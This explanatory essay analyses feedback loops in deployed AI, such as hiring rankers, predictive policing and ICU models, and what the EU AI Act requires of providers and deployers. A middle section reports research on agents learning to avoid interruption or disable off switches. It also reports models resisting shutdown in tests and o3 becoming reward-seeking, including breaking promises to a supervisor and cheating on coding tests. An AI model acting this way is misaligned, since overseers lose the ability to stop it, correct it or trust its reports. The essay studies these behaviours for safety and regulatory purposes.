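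Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance on a visit to B, and the urn starts with ten balls of each colour. On the first day, the chance of a new record is 0.5 × 0.10 = 5% for A and 0.5 × 0.11 = 5.5% for B. B therefore accounts for 52.4% of the expected new records, which matches its true share of crime. The table shows what happens as B's share of patrols rises.

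| B's share of patrols | Chance of a new record in A | Chance of a new record in B | B's share of expected new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 4.0% | 6.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 2.0% | 8.8% | 81.5% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 9.9% | 90.8% |

B's share of new records is always higher than its share of patrols, so its share of all records keeps growing. In every round, the officer counts the difference in crime again, even though that difference has already led to extra patrols in B. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run B gets all the patrols, although 52.4% would match its share of crime.

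The proof does not establish how long this takes. In an urn that keeps every ball, old records slow the shift, and with a gap this small it could be extremely slow. The shift is much faster if the police use only the latest round of records. With many patrols in each round, the ratio of B's patrols to A's then grows by about 10% per round. From an even start, B gets 72% of patrols after ten rounds and 91% after 24. The ranking tool resembles this faster version because the provider trains each model only on the previous month's shortlists.

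If the two districts have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, so the police never learn that the rates are equal. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with data on drug crime in Oakland, California. The busier of two districts should have received 56.7% of patrols, but in the simulation it eventually received all of them.

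Crimes that residents report reduce the problem, because they enter the records wherever the officer is. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, if these reports have the same weight as the officer's discoveries, B's long-run share of patrols is 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful.

Their correction discards some of the officer's discoveries. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball has the other colour. The police therefore discard a larger share of the crimes found in districts the officer visits more often. If B gets 90% of patrols, they discard 90% of the crimes found in B and 10% of those found in A. The chance of adding a record is then 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.99% for B and 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.90% for A. The patrol frequencies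 cancel out because both results contain the same product, 0.9 × 0.1, which leaves the true ratio of the crime rates, 11 to 10.

Ensign and colleagues applied the same filter to a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program. Its predictions were still noisy, but they fluctuated around the correct ratio instead of moving further and further from it. The filter discards data and cannot help with a district that no officer visits. It also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go.

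### The Fundamental Rights Agency's simulation

FRA tested how different prediction methods affect this kind of loop. In one simulation, two districts had the same true crime rate, but the police initially sent 20% of patrols to district 1 and 80% to district 2. When they allocated patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the biased split stayed at 20 to 80. When they used naive Bayes, a basic machine learning method, district 2 had all the patrols after about 40 weeks.

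The agency then started with equal crime rates and equal patrols. The naive Bayes model still ended up sending every patrol to district 1 in five runs and to district 2 in the other five. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in another. The model had amplified random variation in the data. For the ranking tool, this means that an unbiased model in January would not guarantee an unbiased model in June, and that the provider could not know in advance which applicants would lose out.

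FRA acknowledges that these simulations leave out the people who would question such results in a real police force. It found that correcting historical data did little on its own, while a technical limit on extreme predictions helped somewhat. More broadly, it recommended maintaining a "clean" source of fresh data that the model's predictions have not influenced.

### When a correct prediction spoils the data

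A loop can also start because a system works well. Suppose a model warns that a patient in intensive care is likely to die, doctors respond with closer monitoring and better treatment, and the patient survives. The hospital's records now link alarming test results with survival. A model trained on enough of these records will underestimate how dangerous the results are. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) calls the changed outcome a label inversion.

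They simulated its effects with data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. To test retraining, they divided one hospital's intensive care records into ten equal periods. They trained a model to predict deaths in one period, simulated its use in the next, retrained it on the resulting records, and repeated the process. To represent successful treatment, they changed the outcome from death to survival for a fixed share of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted. After each update, they set the alarm threshold so that the model would catch 90% of deaths.

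With that share at only 5%, specificity after a single retraining was 0.27, compared with 0.44 for a model whose predictions had no effect on the records. Out of every 100 patients who survived, the model raised a false alarm for 73 instead of 56. Performance levelled off after two or three retrainings. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity was 0.48 instead of 0.60. The simulation also allowed for slight neglect of patients whom the model rated as safe, so successful treatment may not account for the whole loss. For the version of the study published in October 2023, ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives a 9% to 39% loss of specificity after one retraining. The fall from 0.44 to 0.27 is at the upper end of that range.

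Vaid and colleagues tried giving the model data on which patients' doctors had acted on a prediction, and separately tried leaving those patients out of the training data. Neither remedy fully restored specificity, and both require hospitals to record when staff act on a prediction. Without such records, a hospital may also misjudge the model it is already using, because a correct warning that saved a patient looks like a false alarm.

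Article 15(4) addresses biased outputs, so it is an awkward fit for this loop, in which the first model's outputs are correct. But the retrained model tends to underestimate risk, which is bias in the statistical sense. Article 15(1) also requires consistent accuracy, whether or not the outputs count as biased.

In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid argues that the findings apply equally outside health care. They would apply to a model that predicts which employees are about to resign, if managers then persuade those employees to stay. They are less relevant to the ranking tool, because a low score does not improve a bad applicant. The tool's main problem is that some outcomes are never observed.

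### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

The ranking tool's training data does not include how rejected applicants would have performed in the job. FRA makes the same point about recruitment models that learn from employees' performance, since employers have performance data only for the people they hire. The data in the example is even more limited, because the provider trains the tool on shortlists, which show only what recruiters thought of the applications they read and not how the successful applicants performed.

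A hiring tool's scores can distort the data used to train its next version. Suppose a retail chain uses a tool that deducts points for career breaks, and 100 people with career breaks and 100 equally good people without them apply for jobs. Because of the deduction, recruiters read 40 applications from people with career breaks and 60 from the others before they stop. They shortlist a quarter of the applications they read from each group, or 10 people with career breaks and 15 without. The provider counts everyone else as a negative example, including the 100 people whose applications nobody opened. In the training data, a career break now appears to reduce the chance of being shortlisted by a third, although the recruiters treated both groups alike. If the next model increases the deduction, recruiters will read even fewer applications from people with career breaks.

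The provider can partly fix this by leaving unread applications out of the training data, which requires only a log of the applications recruiters opened. The tool's own ranking would then no longer count as evidence against the people at the bottom, but the training data would still lack information about them.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly a model can go wrong when it learns only from the people it accepted. In the paper's example, one tenth of people have a certain characteristic, and the model can give it a weight between zero and a fixed maximum. Everyone would succeed if accepted. If the model could learn from all outcomes, the best weight would be zero, because any positive weight lowers the prediction for the other nine tenths. But a model that starts with a positive weight accepts only people with the characteristic,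 and all of them succeed. Retraining therefore pushes the weight up to the maximum, as far as possible from the best value, even though the population never changed and every acceptance was correct.

Data from other employers may not fill the gap left by rejected applicants if those employers use the same supplier. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and a co-author, 2026) analysed 4 million job applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would explain. When every employer rejects an applicant, none of them has a record of how that person performs in the job.

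### Remedies and their costs

The table applies four remedies to the ranking tool. The numbers are invented.

| Remedy | How it would work | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | For each vacancy, recruiters also read five applications chosen at random. | Recruiters' time | Recruiters' own prejudices, and slow learning about small groups |
| Reweighting | If an application had a one-in-five chance of reaching a recruiter, it counts five times in training. | Less stable models, and detailed logs | Applications that had no chance of reaching a recruiter |
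| Held-out group | Recruiters fill 5% of vacancies without seeing scores, and the provider trains only on those. | No help from the tool for these vacancies, and much less training data | Recruiters' own prejudices |
| Independent labels | A panel judges a random sample of applications without seeing scores. | The panel's time | Prejudices that the panel shares, and performance in the job |

Random exploration is the most direct remedy because it produces evidence about people whom the tool would otherwise hide, but this evidence accumulates slowly. With 100 vacancies a month, recruiters would read 500 extra applications a month. If a tenth of these came from people with career breaks and recruiters shortlisted a quarter of that group, the group's estimated shortlisting rate would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points after one month and still about 3.5 points after a year.

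An algorithm can also choose whom to explore. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) compared two ways of choosing applicants for interview, using a large American company's data on applications for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. A conventional model picked the applicants most likely to be hired. An exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty, so it favoured applicants who might be very good but about whom it had little information. The researchers updated each model with the known results of its own choices.

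| Who chooses | Share of interviewees who are Black or Hispanic | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Exploration reduced the estimated hiring rate by five points compared with the conventional model, but the rate was still far above the recruiters'. This is the best evidence that the loss from exploration can be acceptable in hiring. But the researchers had to estimate outcomes for people the company never interviewed. They also measured success mainly by whether the company hired someone, so the results would reflect any prejudice among its interviewers.

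Li and colleagues made those estimates by reweighting, which gives more weight to interviewed applicants who resemble people the company seldom interviewed. The method works only if the recruiters did not rely on important information that is missing from the data. The researchers consider this realistic because the recruiters had little more than the CV when they decided. Ensign's correction uses the same principle but drops over-represented records instead of giving them less weight. Neither method can help with applicants who had no chance of an interview. The ranking tool sorts strictly by score, so someone in 150th place may have no chance of reaching a recruiter. The provider would need some random exploration before it could use reweighting.

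A held-out group is relatively harmless in recruitment, where it mainly takes extra time. In intensive care, it could mean withholding useful warnings from patients, which would be hard to justify. Independent labels avoid that problem but need a lot of work. If three recruiters each spent two minutes on each of 500 applications a month, the panel would need 50 hours a month. The provider in the example already has a panel for its 2,000 test applications, but the panel's judgements only help it detect a bad model. To weaken the feedback loop, the provider would need further judgements to train on.

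Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no new outcome data. For each rejected person, the provider sets a range for the chance of success and trains the model against an approximate worst case within it. For a common type of model, the possible error after one retraining is proportional to the share of people rejected multiplied by the average width of their ranges. If the tool rejected 80% of applicants and the provider put their chances between 20% and 60%, that product would be 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Narrowing the range to 30–50% would halve it. In a simulation of lending, the method did nearly as well as training on complete data. But somebody has to justify the ranges, and without outside evidence they run from 0 to 100%.

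Some feedback loops cause losses that no algorithm can avoid. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) models an employer whose past hires influence how it judges later candidates. In this model, even an algorithm given an exact description of the bias must make some poor choices before it can identify the best candidates. Article 15(4) therefore cannot sensibly require providers to eliminate every loop.

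The Act can require the provider of a tool that ranks job applications to do more than retrain it each month on recruiters' raw shortlists. The provider could exclude unread applications from the training data, have recruiters read a few of them at random, and give more weight to the applications that were less likely to reach a recruiter. Statisticians published this weighting method for surveys in 1952. A provider that took none of these steps would struggle to show that it had reduced the risk of feedback loops "as far as possible". These measures would still leave the recruiters' own prejudices in the data, so the provider would also need independent labels or evidence about job performance.

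### What the overseer can see

Suppose that in June the retail chain's overseer checks the ranked list of applicants for a warehouse supervisor vacancy. The top 20 are well qualified, and the recruiters have shortlisted eight of them. The applicant ranked fortieth has a career break and slightly less experience than those above. Each applicant's rank seems defensible, and the overseer has no reason to suspect a feedback loop.

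Common quality measures can even improve as the loop gets stronger. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes self-fulfilling loops, in which a model leads people to make decisions that confirm its predictions. If recruiters mostly read the top of the list, their shortlists will mostly agree with the tool. A provider that measures accuracy against those shortlists may report a steady 90% while the tool's deduction for career breaks grows. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure consistency by how little a metric varies over time, so the tool could also appear to meet the consistency requirement in Article 15(1).

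People can also disappear from the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* gives the example of speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers. They stop using it, so the provider receives recordings only from native speakers and may not notice the problem. If people with career breaks stop applying to the chain, complaints and corrections will also become rarer, which the overseer could easily mistake for an improvement.

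*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes auditing individual decisions with a counterfactual test that measures the effect of protected attributes, such as age or sex, in score points. The overseer could use a similar test for career breaks by scoring an application with and without the break. If the June model gives 62 points with the break and 74 without it, the deduction is 12 points. The same test on the January model would show that the deduction used to be 5 points. But the overseer still would not know whether the increase came from the loop or from a change in what recruiters wanted.

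Other patterns appear only across many employers. In Bommasani and Bana's data, about 26% of the applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on their group under US employment standards. An overseer who sees only one employer's vacancies may miss a pattern like this that the vendor could find. The figures do not show that a feedback loop caused the disparities.

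FRA recommends that organisations using predictive algorithms assess them before deployment and regularly afterwards, because bias can grow when outputs become the basis for updates. The retail chain can count who reaches the top 20 each month, but it needs the provider's help to find out why the numbers change. The randomly selected applications would be the most useful comparison. If recruiters reading these shortlist people with career breaks as often as others, but the tool's deduction keeps growing, the recruiters' judgement is unlikely to be the cause. The provider should then look for the loop in its training data. The overseer's own corrections complicate this comparison if they also enter the training data.

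## What a system learns from being corrected or stopped

When the retail chain's overseer moves an applicant with a career break from fortieth place to fifth, recruiters may read and shortlist that application, and the provider trains the next model on the shortlist. Overseers who use their Article 14 powers can therefore change the system they oversee.

Cursor already trains its models on users' reactions. Jackson and colleagues report a live comparison in which dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. Fewer complaints alone could mean that the model improved or that its mistakes became harder to notice. The rise in retained edits makes improvement more likely, although unnoticed mistakes also stay in the code.

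### Three effects of training on corrections

The system may learn the correction as the overseer intended. Suppose the January model deducts 5 points for a career break, and the overseer moves these applicants up by the equivalent of 5 points. The February model then reproduces the corrected rankings and no longer makes the deduction.

The system may also copy the overseer's errors, and this can begin a month later. Suppose the overseer keeps moving these applicants up out of habit, although only the January model needed that correction. The corrected February rankings then give them a 5-point advantage, which the March model learns, and by April the advantage is 10 points. In practice the shift would be slower, because an overseer corrects only some of the rankings.

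A model can also learn things that merely accompany a correction. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. An unrewarded trait that tended to occur in good actions still became more common during training. If most of the applicants whom the overseer moves up happen to live near a store, the ranking tool may learn to favour short commutes.

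Finally, the system may learn to avoid situations in which people correct it, whether or not the fault has been fixed. The ranking tool can do little of this, because it scores each application separately and cannot choose which situations it encounters. If the provider treated every override as a penalty, however, training would favour any ranking that the overseer leaves alone, including one with faults that the overseer tends to miss. The risk is greater for systems that choose a sequence of actions, because an early choice can determine whether a person intervenes later.

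### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the standard theoretical account of learned avoidance. Its example is a robot that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, because carrying is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing for that trip. A trip therefore earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting. The robot learns to stay inside, although nobody meant to discourage it from going out.

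An agent is safely interruptible if it ends up behaving as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. It then has no reason to avoid interruptions or to seek them. Formally, the agent has its own policy π, which is its rule for choosing actions. During an interruption it follows a different policy that its designers impose, such as one that makes a robot walk back inside. An interruption occurs at step *t* with probability θₜ × *I*, where *I* is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the situation and θₜ is a ceiling that rises towards 1. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for any *I* and any imposed policy, there is a sequence of ceilings with which π becomes as good as the best uninterrupted policy in the long run. The comparison starts from the situations that the interrupted agent reaches.

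Whether an agent meets this condition depends on how it learns. Orseau and Armstrong compare two learning rules that estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. Both rules use a number γ, below 1, to give later rewards less weight.

- Q-learning moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the best action available next.
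- Sarsa moves it towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next.

Suppose the robot is outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and walking back empty-handed is worth 0. On half its trips, a person forces it to walk back. Leaving aside γ and later tasks, Q-learning values going outside at 1, because it always uses the value of the better action, even when the robot had to take the other one. Sarsa averages the values of the actions the robot took, which gives 0.5. The Q-learning robot therefore keeps going out, while the Sarsa robot stays inside and sorts boxes.

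Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn about the best policy while the agent follows another. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of what the agent does, including what it does when interrupted. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When somebody interrupts the agent, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the person imposed.

The proof for these two rules assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and rewards within fixed bounds. The agent must try every action in every situation infinitely often, with learning steps that shrink at a suitable rate. Orseau and Armstrong also assume the designers chose the right reward. The result covers only what the agent eventually learns, so it doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave in its first month.

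The agent's ceiling θₜ limits the probability that it stops when someone presses the stop button. The ceiling has to stay below 1 during learning, or the agent might never explore the situations in which people interrupt it. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, θₜ = 1 − 1/log *t*, about one press in 14 would still have no effect after a million steps. An overseer could hardly accept such a button under Article 14. The developer could let the agent explore in a simulation and make the real button work every time, but the result would then depend on how accurate the simulation is.

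Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. In this version, the shortfall disappears on average over time. They offer it as a counter-example to the idea that a superintelligent agent would necessarily resist shutdown.

### Later theory and today's language-model agents

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended safe interruptibility to several agents that learn at the same time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classed policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model's behaviour directly to increase its reward, as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes fixes this.

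Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that how an agent responds to interventions depends on the objective its learning rule approaches in the long run, rather than on whether it learns on-policy or off-policy. Q-learning and one version of Sarsa approach the policy that would be best if nobody changed the agent's actions. Methods that search directly for the highest total reward take every intervention into account.

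Two small simulated worlds in the same paper show a drawback of ignoring interventions. In one, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless it disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but this made many of its later actions random. The algorithms that left the switch alone also drank the whisky, and those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. An algorithm can get both right only if its designers can choose which interventions count as part of the task.

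In a third test, the reward contained a flaw that the Q-learning agent kept trying to exploit, and the supervisor kept stopping the agent. Langlois and Everitt consider this arguably better than the higher-scoring alternatives, because the flaw was obvious to the supervisor. An overseer can more easily correct a system that misbehaves openly than one that has learned to account for the checks.

The guarantee for Q-learning does not carry over to most of today's language-model agents. Developers commonly train these agents with policy-gradient methods, as Cursor does with Tab, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safe in this sense. An agent that reads and writes text also seldom meets the same situation twice, let alone infinitely often. Langlois and Everitt's analysis suggests training will favour behaviour that leads to fewer interruptions if it maximises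 reward and interrupted tasks earn less.

That prediction applies only if the interruptions are part of the training. Stopping an agent with fixed weights does not change the model unless the provider later trains on that session. An agent with a memory could also carry a note about the stop into its next task.

Most published measurements test whether finished models stop when told to, rather than what systems learn from being stopped. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases in three settings, with several models near zero. Results on the effect of training are older. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more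 training on human feedback. That study used questionnaires, so it measured stated preferences.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that such evidence supports broad conclusions. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues, the three most capable of thirteen models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 0% and 2% for two of them, but only to 72% for the third. Thorstad adds that another team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by giving clearer instructions. None of these tests involved retraining a model on sessions that people had stopped, so they don't settle whether the prediction about learned avoidance is correct.

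### Models that learn to please the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) gives more direct evidence that reinforcement learning can move a model towards trying to satisfy whatever scores it, which the paper calls reward-seeking. It uses "grader" for the program that assigns rewards in training, an evaluator in a test or a monitor in use. Observing good behaviour is not enough to rule out reward-seeking, because a model that follows its grader acts the same as one that follows its developers as long as the grader's criteria match what the developers want.

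The researchers therefore changed what models believed by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and a developer that prefers single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The more closely each copy follows its grader's preference, the more reward-seeking the original model is.

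Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader against users and developers at later stages. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and developers, the results changed comparatively little between stages.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also reports a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

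| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late stage, whether the model did what it had said it would do depended largely on its beliefs about the grader's preference. The method also detected a change in two models that another organisation had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

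The evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was clear in some tests and doubtful in others. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend.

If a provider rewards a language-model system whenever its overseer approves, the overseer becomes the grader. The o3 results give reason to suspect that such training would make the system pursue approval itself more strongly. Good conduct in the cases the overseer checks would then be weaker evidence of good conduct in the cases the overseer does not check. But o3's grader was automated, and nobody in this study trained a model on human overseers' approval. The results also do not imply that such a model would resist correction, since it might readily accept corrections wherever it expected the overseer to look.

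The ranking tool is much simpler. It has no concept of an overseer and can only learn statistical patterns in what recruiters accept. A provider that replaced it with a language-model agent rewarded for recruiters' approval would have to take the o3 results more seriously.

### Whether the Act requires providers to deal with this

The Act does not mention training on overrides or stops. Three of its provisions could apply, and they fit the three effects unevenly.

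Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" for as long as it is in use. Under Article 14(2), oversight especially targets risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements. A safeguard of last resort that weakens each time someone uses it is hard to call effective. However, the override and stop controls still work, learning from corrections is often desirable, and nothing in Article 14 forbids it. The article therefore probably covers learned avoidance if training makes faults harder for the overseer to notice or correct. It provides little basis for objecting to a model that has copied an overseer's mistake, because the overseer can still see and reverse the result.

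The feedback-loop rule in Article 15(4) looks like a closer match, because the ranking influences which applicants the overseer notices and corrects, and those corrections influence the next model. But the rule is about biased outputs, whereas an override is a person's decision and often removes bias. When the tool first copies an overseer's error, the bias comes from the overseer. The rule applies more clearly a month later, when the tool's own biased rankings begin to influence new shortlists.

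Another part of Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act may fill that gap. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, particularly those arising from "their interaction with natural persons". A model that turns an overseer's outdated habit into a 10-point advantage is not resilient in this sense. When a system keeps learning, a mistaken correction becomes part of how it operates, so the provision could apply even if it only concerns errors during operation, such as a mistyped entry. The rule on data poisoning in Article 15(5) does not help, because it covers manipulation by unauthorised third parties, and the overseer is authorised.

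Article 9 is the strongest basis. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must identify "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. Paragraph 3 limits this to risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and the choice of training data is part of design. Under paragraph 4, providers must also consider how the Act's requirements interact. For example, overrides made under Article 14 can alter a model's accuracy and bias, which fall under Article 15.

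A provider could fairly argue that learned avoidance is not reasonably foreseeable in the recruitment ranking tool, since the theory concerns agents that plan ahead and the measurements come from coding. That argument would be much less convincing for an agent trained by reinforcement learning on its users' reactions, because researchers have described the problem since 2016. Copied errors are foreseeable in both cases, because a model trained on people's decisions will also learn their mistakes. These errors also threaten a fundamental right if they lead to discrimination.

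Article 9 sets a modest requirement. The provider must consider the risk, reduce it as far as technically feasible and judge what remains to be acceptable. Paragraph 8 usefully adds testing before launch against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The provider could simulate three months of corrections, some right and some mistaken, and check how much each kind changes the model.

### What the provider of the ranking tool could do

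The simplest precaution is to remove from the training data every ranking that the overseer changed. The model then cannot copy the overseer's habits directly, but it also loses the cases in which the overseer found a fault. The remaining data is also a biased sample. Suppose 300 people with career breaks apply in June and the overseer moves up 20 of them. Recruiters shortlist 10 of these 20 and 30 of the other 280. The true shortlisting rate is 40 out of 300, or 13.3%. Without the overseer's 20 cases it is 30 out of 280, or 10.7%, so the July model would learn to rate these applicants lower than the recruiters did.

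Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Cursor ran into this problem when it discarded Composer's invalid commands and the model learned to produce more of them. It responded by putting those examples back and counting them as failures. That was right for invalid commands, which are always mistakes, but counting every override as a failure would be riskier. Overseers are sometimes wrong, and penalizing overrides rewards any behavior they fail to notice.

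The provider has several options between discarding corrections and penalising them.

| Use of the overseer's corrections | What it guards against | What it costs or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Leave corrected rankings out of training | Direct copying of the overseer's habits | Evidence of faults, and a fair sample |
| Train on recruiters' later decisions, with no penalty for the override | Learning to avoid correction | Information about how serious the overseer thought the fault was |
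| Have a panel check corrections before training on them | Copying of errors that the panel does not share | The panel's time, and some delay |
| Use corrections only to find faults and build tests | Both copying and avoidance | Automatic improvement, because staff must find and fix each cause |

The second and third options work well together. If three recruiters each spend two minutes on each of the overseer's 20 corrections without seeing the scores, the check takes two hours a month in total. The provider can then train on the corrections that the panel supports. It should still keep a log of all 20, because several corrections made for the same reason suggest a fault in the model even if some were mistaken.

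Stops need separate treatment. Suppose the overseer switches the tool off on 10 June and recruiters read applications in order of arrival until the end of the month. The provider should not record the stop as a bad result for the model to avoid. But a rule that excluded all data connected with the stop would also discard the shortlists from those three weeks, which are as useful for training as a held-out group because recruiters made them without scores.

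In its note before each release, the provider should also tell the overseer when the new model has learned from earlier corrections. For example, once the overseer knows that the deduction for career breaks has fallen from 5 points to zero, they can stop compensating for it.

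## Who must monitor a changing system and act on what they find

The limits in the ranking tool's change control plan cover accuracy, people with career breaks and people who trained abroad, but not age. Suppose that on 20 June 2028 the retail chain's overseer checks the ages of the applicants who reach the top 20. People aged 55 or over have made up 15% of applicants in every month since the launch, but their share of top-20 places has fallen from 14% in January to 8%. The chain does not know the cause, and the provider is unaware of the fall.

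Each company has evidence that the other lacks.

| Information | Retail chain | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings and shortlists | For its own vacancies | For all customers |
| Applicants' dates of birth | Yes, from its application form | No, though CVs give clues |
| Interviews, hires and complaints | Yes | Only if the chain passes them on |
| Model versions, training data and test results | Only what the provider passes on | Yes |

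### Logs and instructions for use

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. These logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also support monitoring by the provider and the deployer.

A learned change is harder to log than a crash because it is spread over thousands of scores that each look normal. The shift will be visible in the logs only if they record which model produced each score and somebody groups the scores by age. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so it does not expressly require the ranking tool to log the model version. Without the version, it would be hard to trace the shift to a particular retraining.

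The tool runs on the provider's servers, so the provider holds most of the logs. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers have to keep only the logs under their control, for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. Six months of logs may be too short a record to detect slow drift. If the overseer had first counted applicants' ages in September, both companies might already have deleted the logs from January.

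The provider also writes the instructions for use. Under Article 13, these must cover the oversight measures, the pre-determined changes, how often the software needs updating and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. The instructions also affect what the chain looks for, because Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions mention career breaks but not age, the chain could arguably fulfil this duty without counting older applicants, even though the chain is the one that has their dates of birth.

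### What the deployer must do

The chain must give its overseer the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is important because an overseer who needs a director's consent to switch off the tool may have to wait days.

The European Union's 2026 amendment did not change this duty, but it weakened the general duty on AI literacy in Article 4. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to take measures that "support the development" of AI literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every company and particularly burdened small ones. The change matters little for the overseer, whom Article 26 still protects, but more for the recruiters, who are not overseers. Recruiters are the most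 likely to notice a good older applicant far down the list, and the chain could probably meet its new duty towards them with one course in January.

If the chain has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may present a risk, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay and suspend use. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 79 Procedure at National Level for Dealing with AI Systems* page shows that these risks include risks to fundamental rights, and age discrimination in hiring is one such risk. However, the Act takes its concept of risk from general product law, under which a risk must exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose.

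The fall from 14% to 8% may have an innocent explanation, such as many of June's vacancies requiring a qualification that few older applicants had. The chain can compare similar vacancies, but it cannot test the January and June models on the same applications. The duty begins when there is reason to think the tool may present a risk, so the chain doesn't have to prove the cause. But if it suspends the tool, recruiters go back to reading applications in order of arrival, which gives the chain a motive to accept the innocent explanation.

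*Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a training text on data protection, overlooks the duty to suspend use when it states that the Act requires deployers to report serious incidents but not to take measures themselves. It correctly states that data protection law can also make deployers responsible for preventing harm. Its example is a university whose forecasting system works badly for students from non-traditional backgrounds, and it suggests that staff could make those students' forecasts by hand. The chain could similarly have recruiters read every application from people aged 55 or over without looking at the scores. That would help the chain's own applicants, but the chain would still have to suspend use if the risk were serious enough, and other employers would go on using the June model.

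### Whether a deployer can refuse an update or demand a rollback

No provision expressly requires the provider to tell others in the chain about each monthly update. The best argument for such a duty is that Article 13 requires the instructions to be complete and correct. If the January instructions state that the tool works equally well for all age groups, and the June model does not, the instructions have become wrong. A provider that planned the retraining and must keep checking whether the system complies has a weak case for arguing that the instructions only had to be correct when it supplied them.

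This argument supports notifying users of changes that affect how they should use the tool, not of every update. Ferrario and Hatherley's thresholds for informing users would suit this approach. But the provider would still decide which changes matter, and in this example it would have sent no notice about age because it never measured the results by age.

The provider's express duty to inform deployers is narrower. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that corrects a non-compliant system must inform its deployers. The provider has no equally clear duty to tell them about an update that made the system non-compliant.

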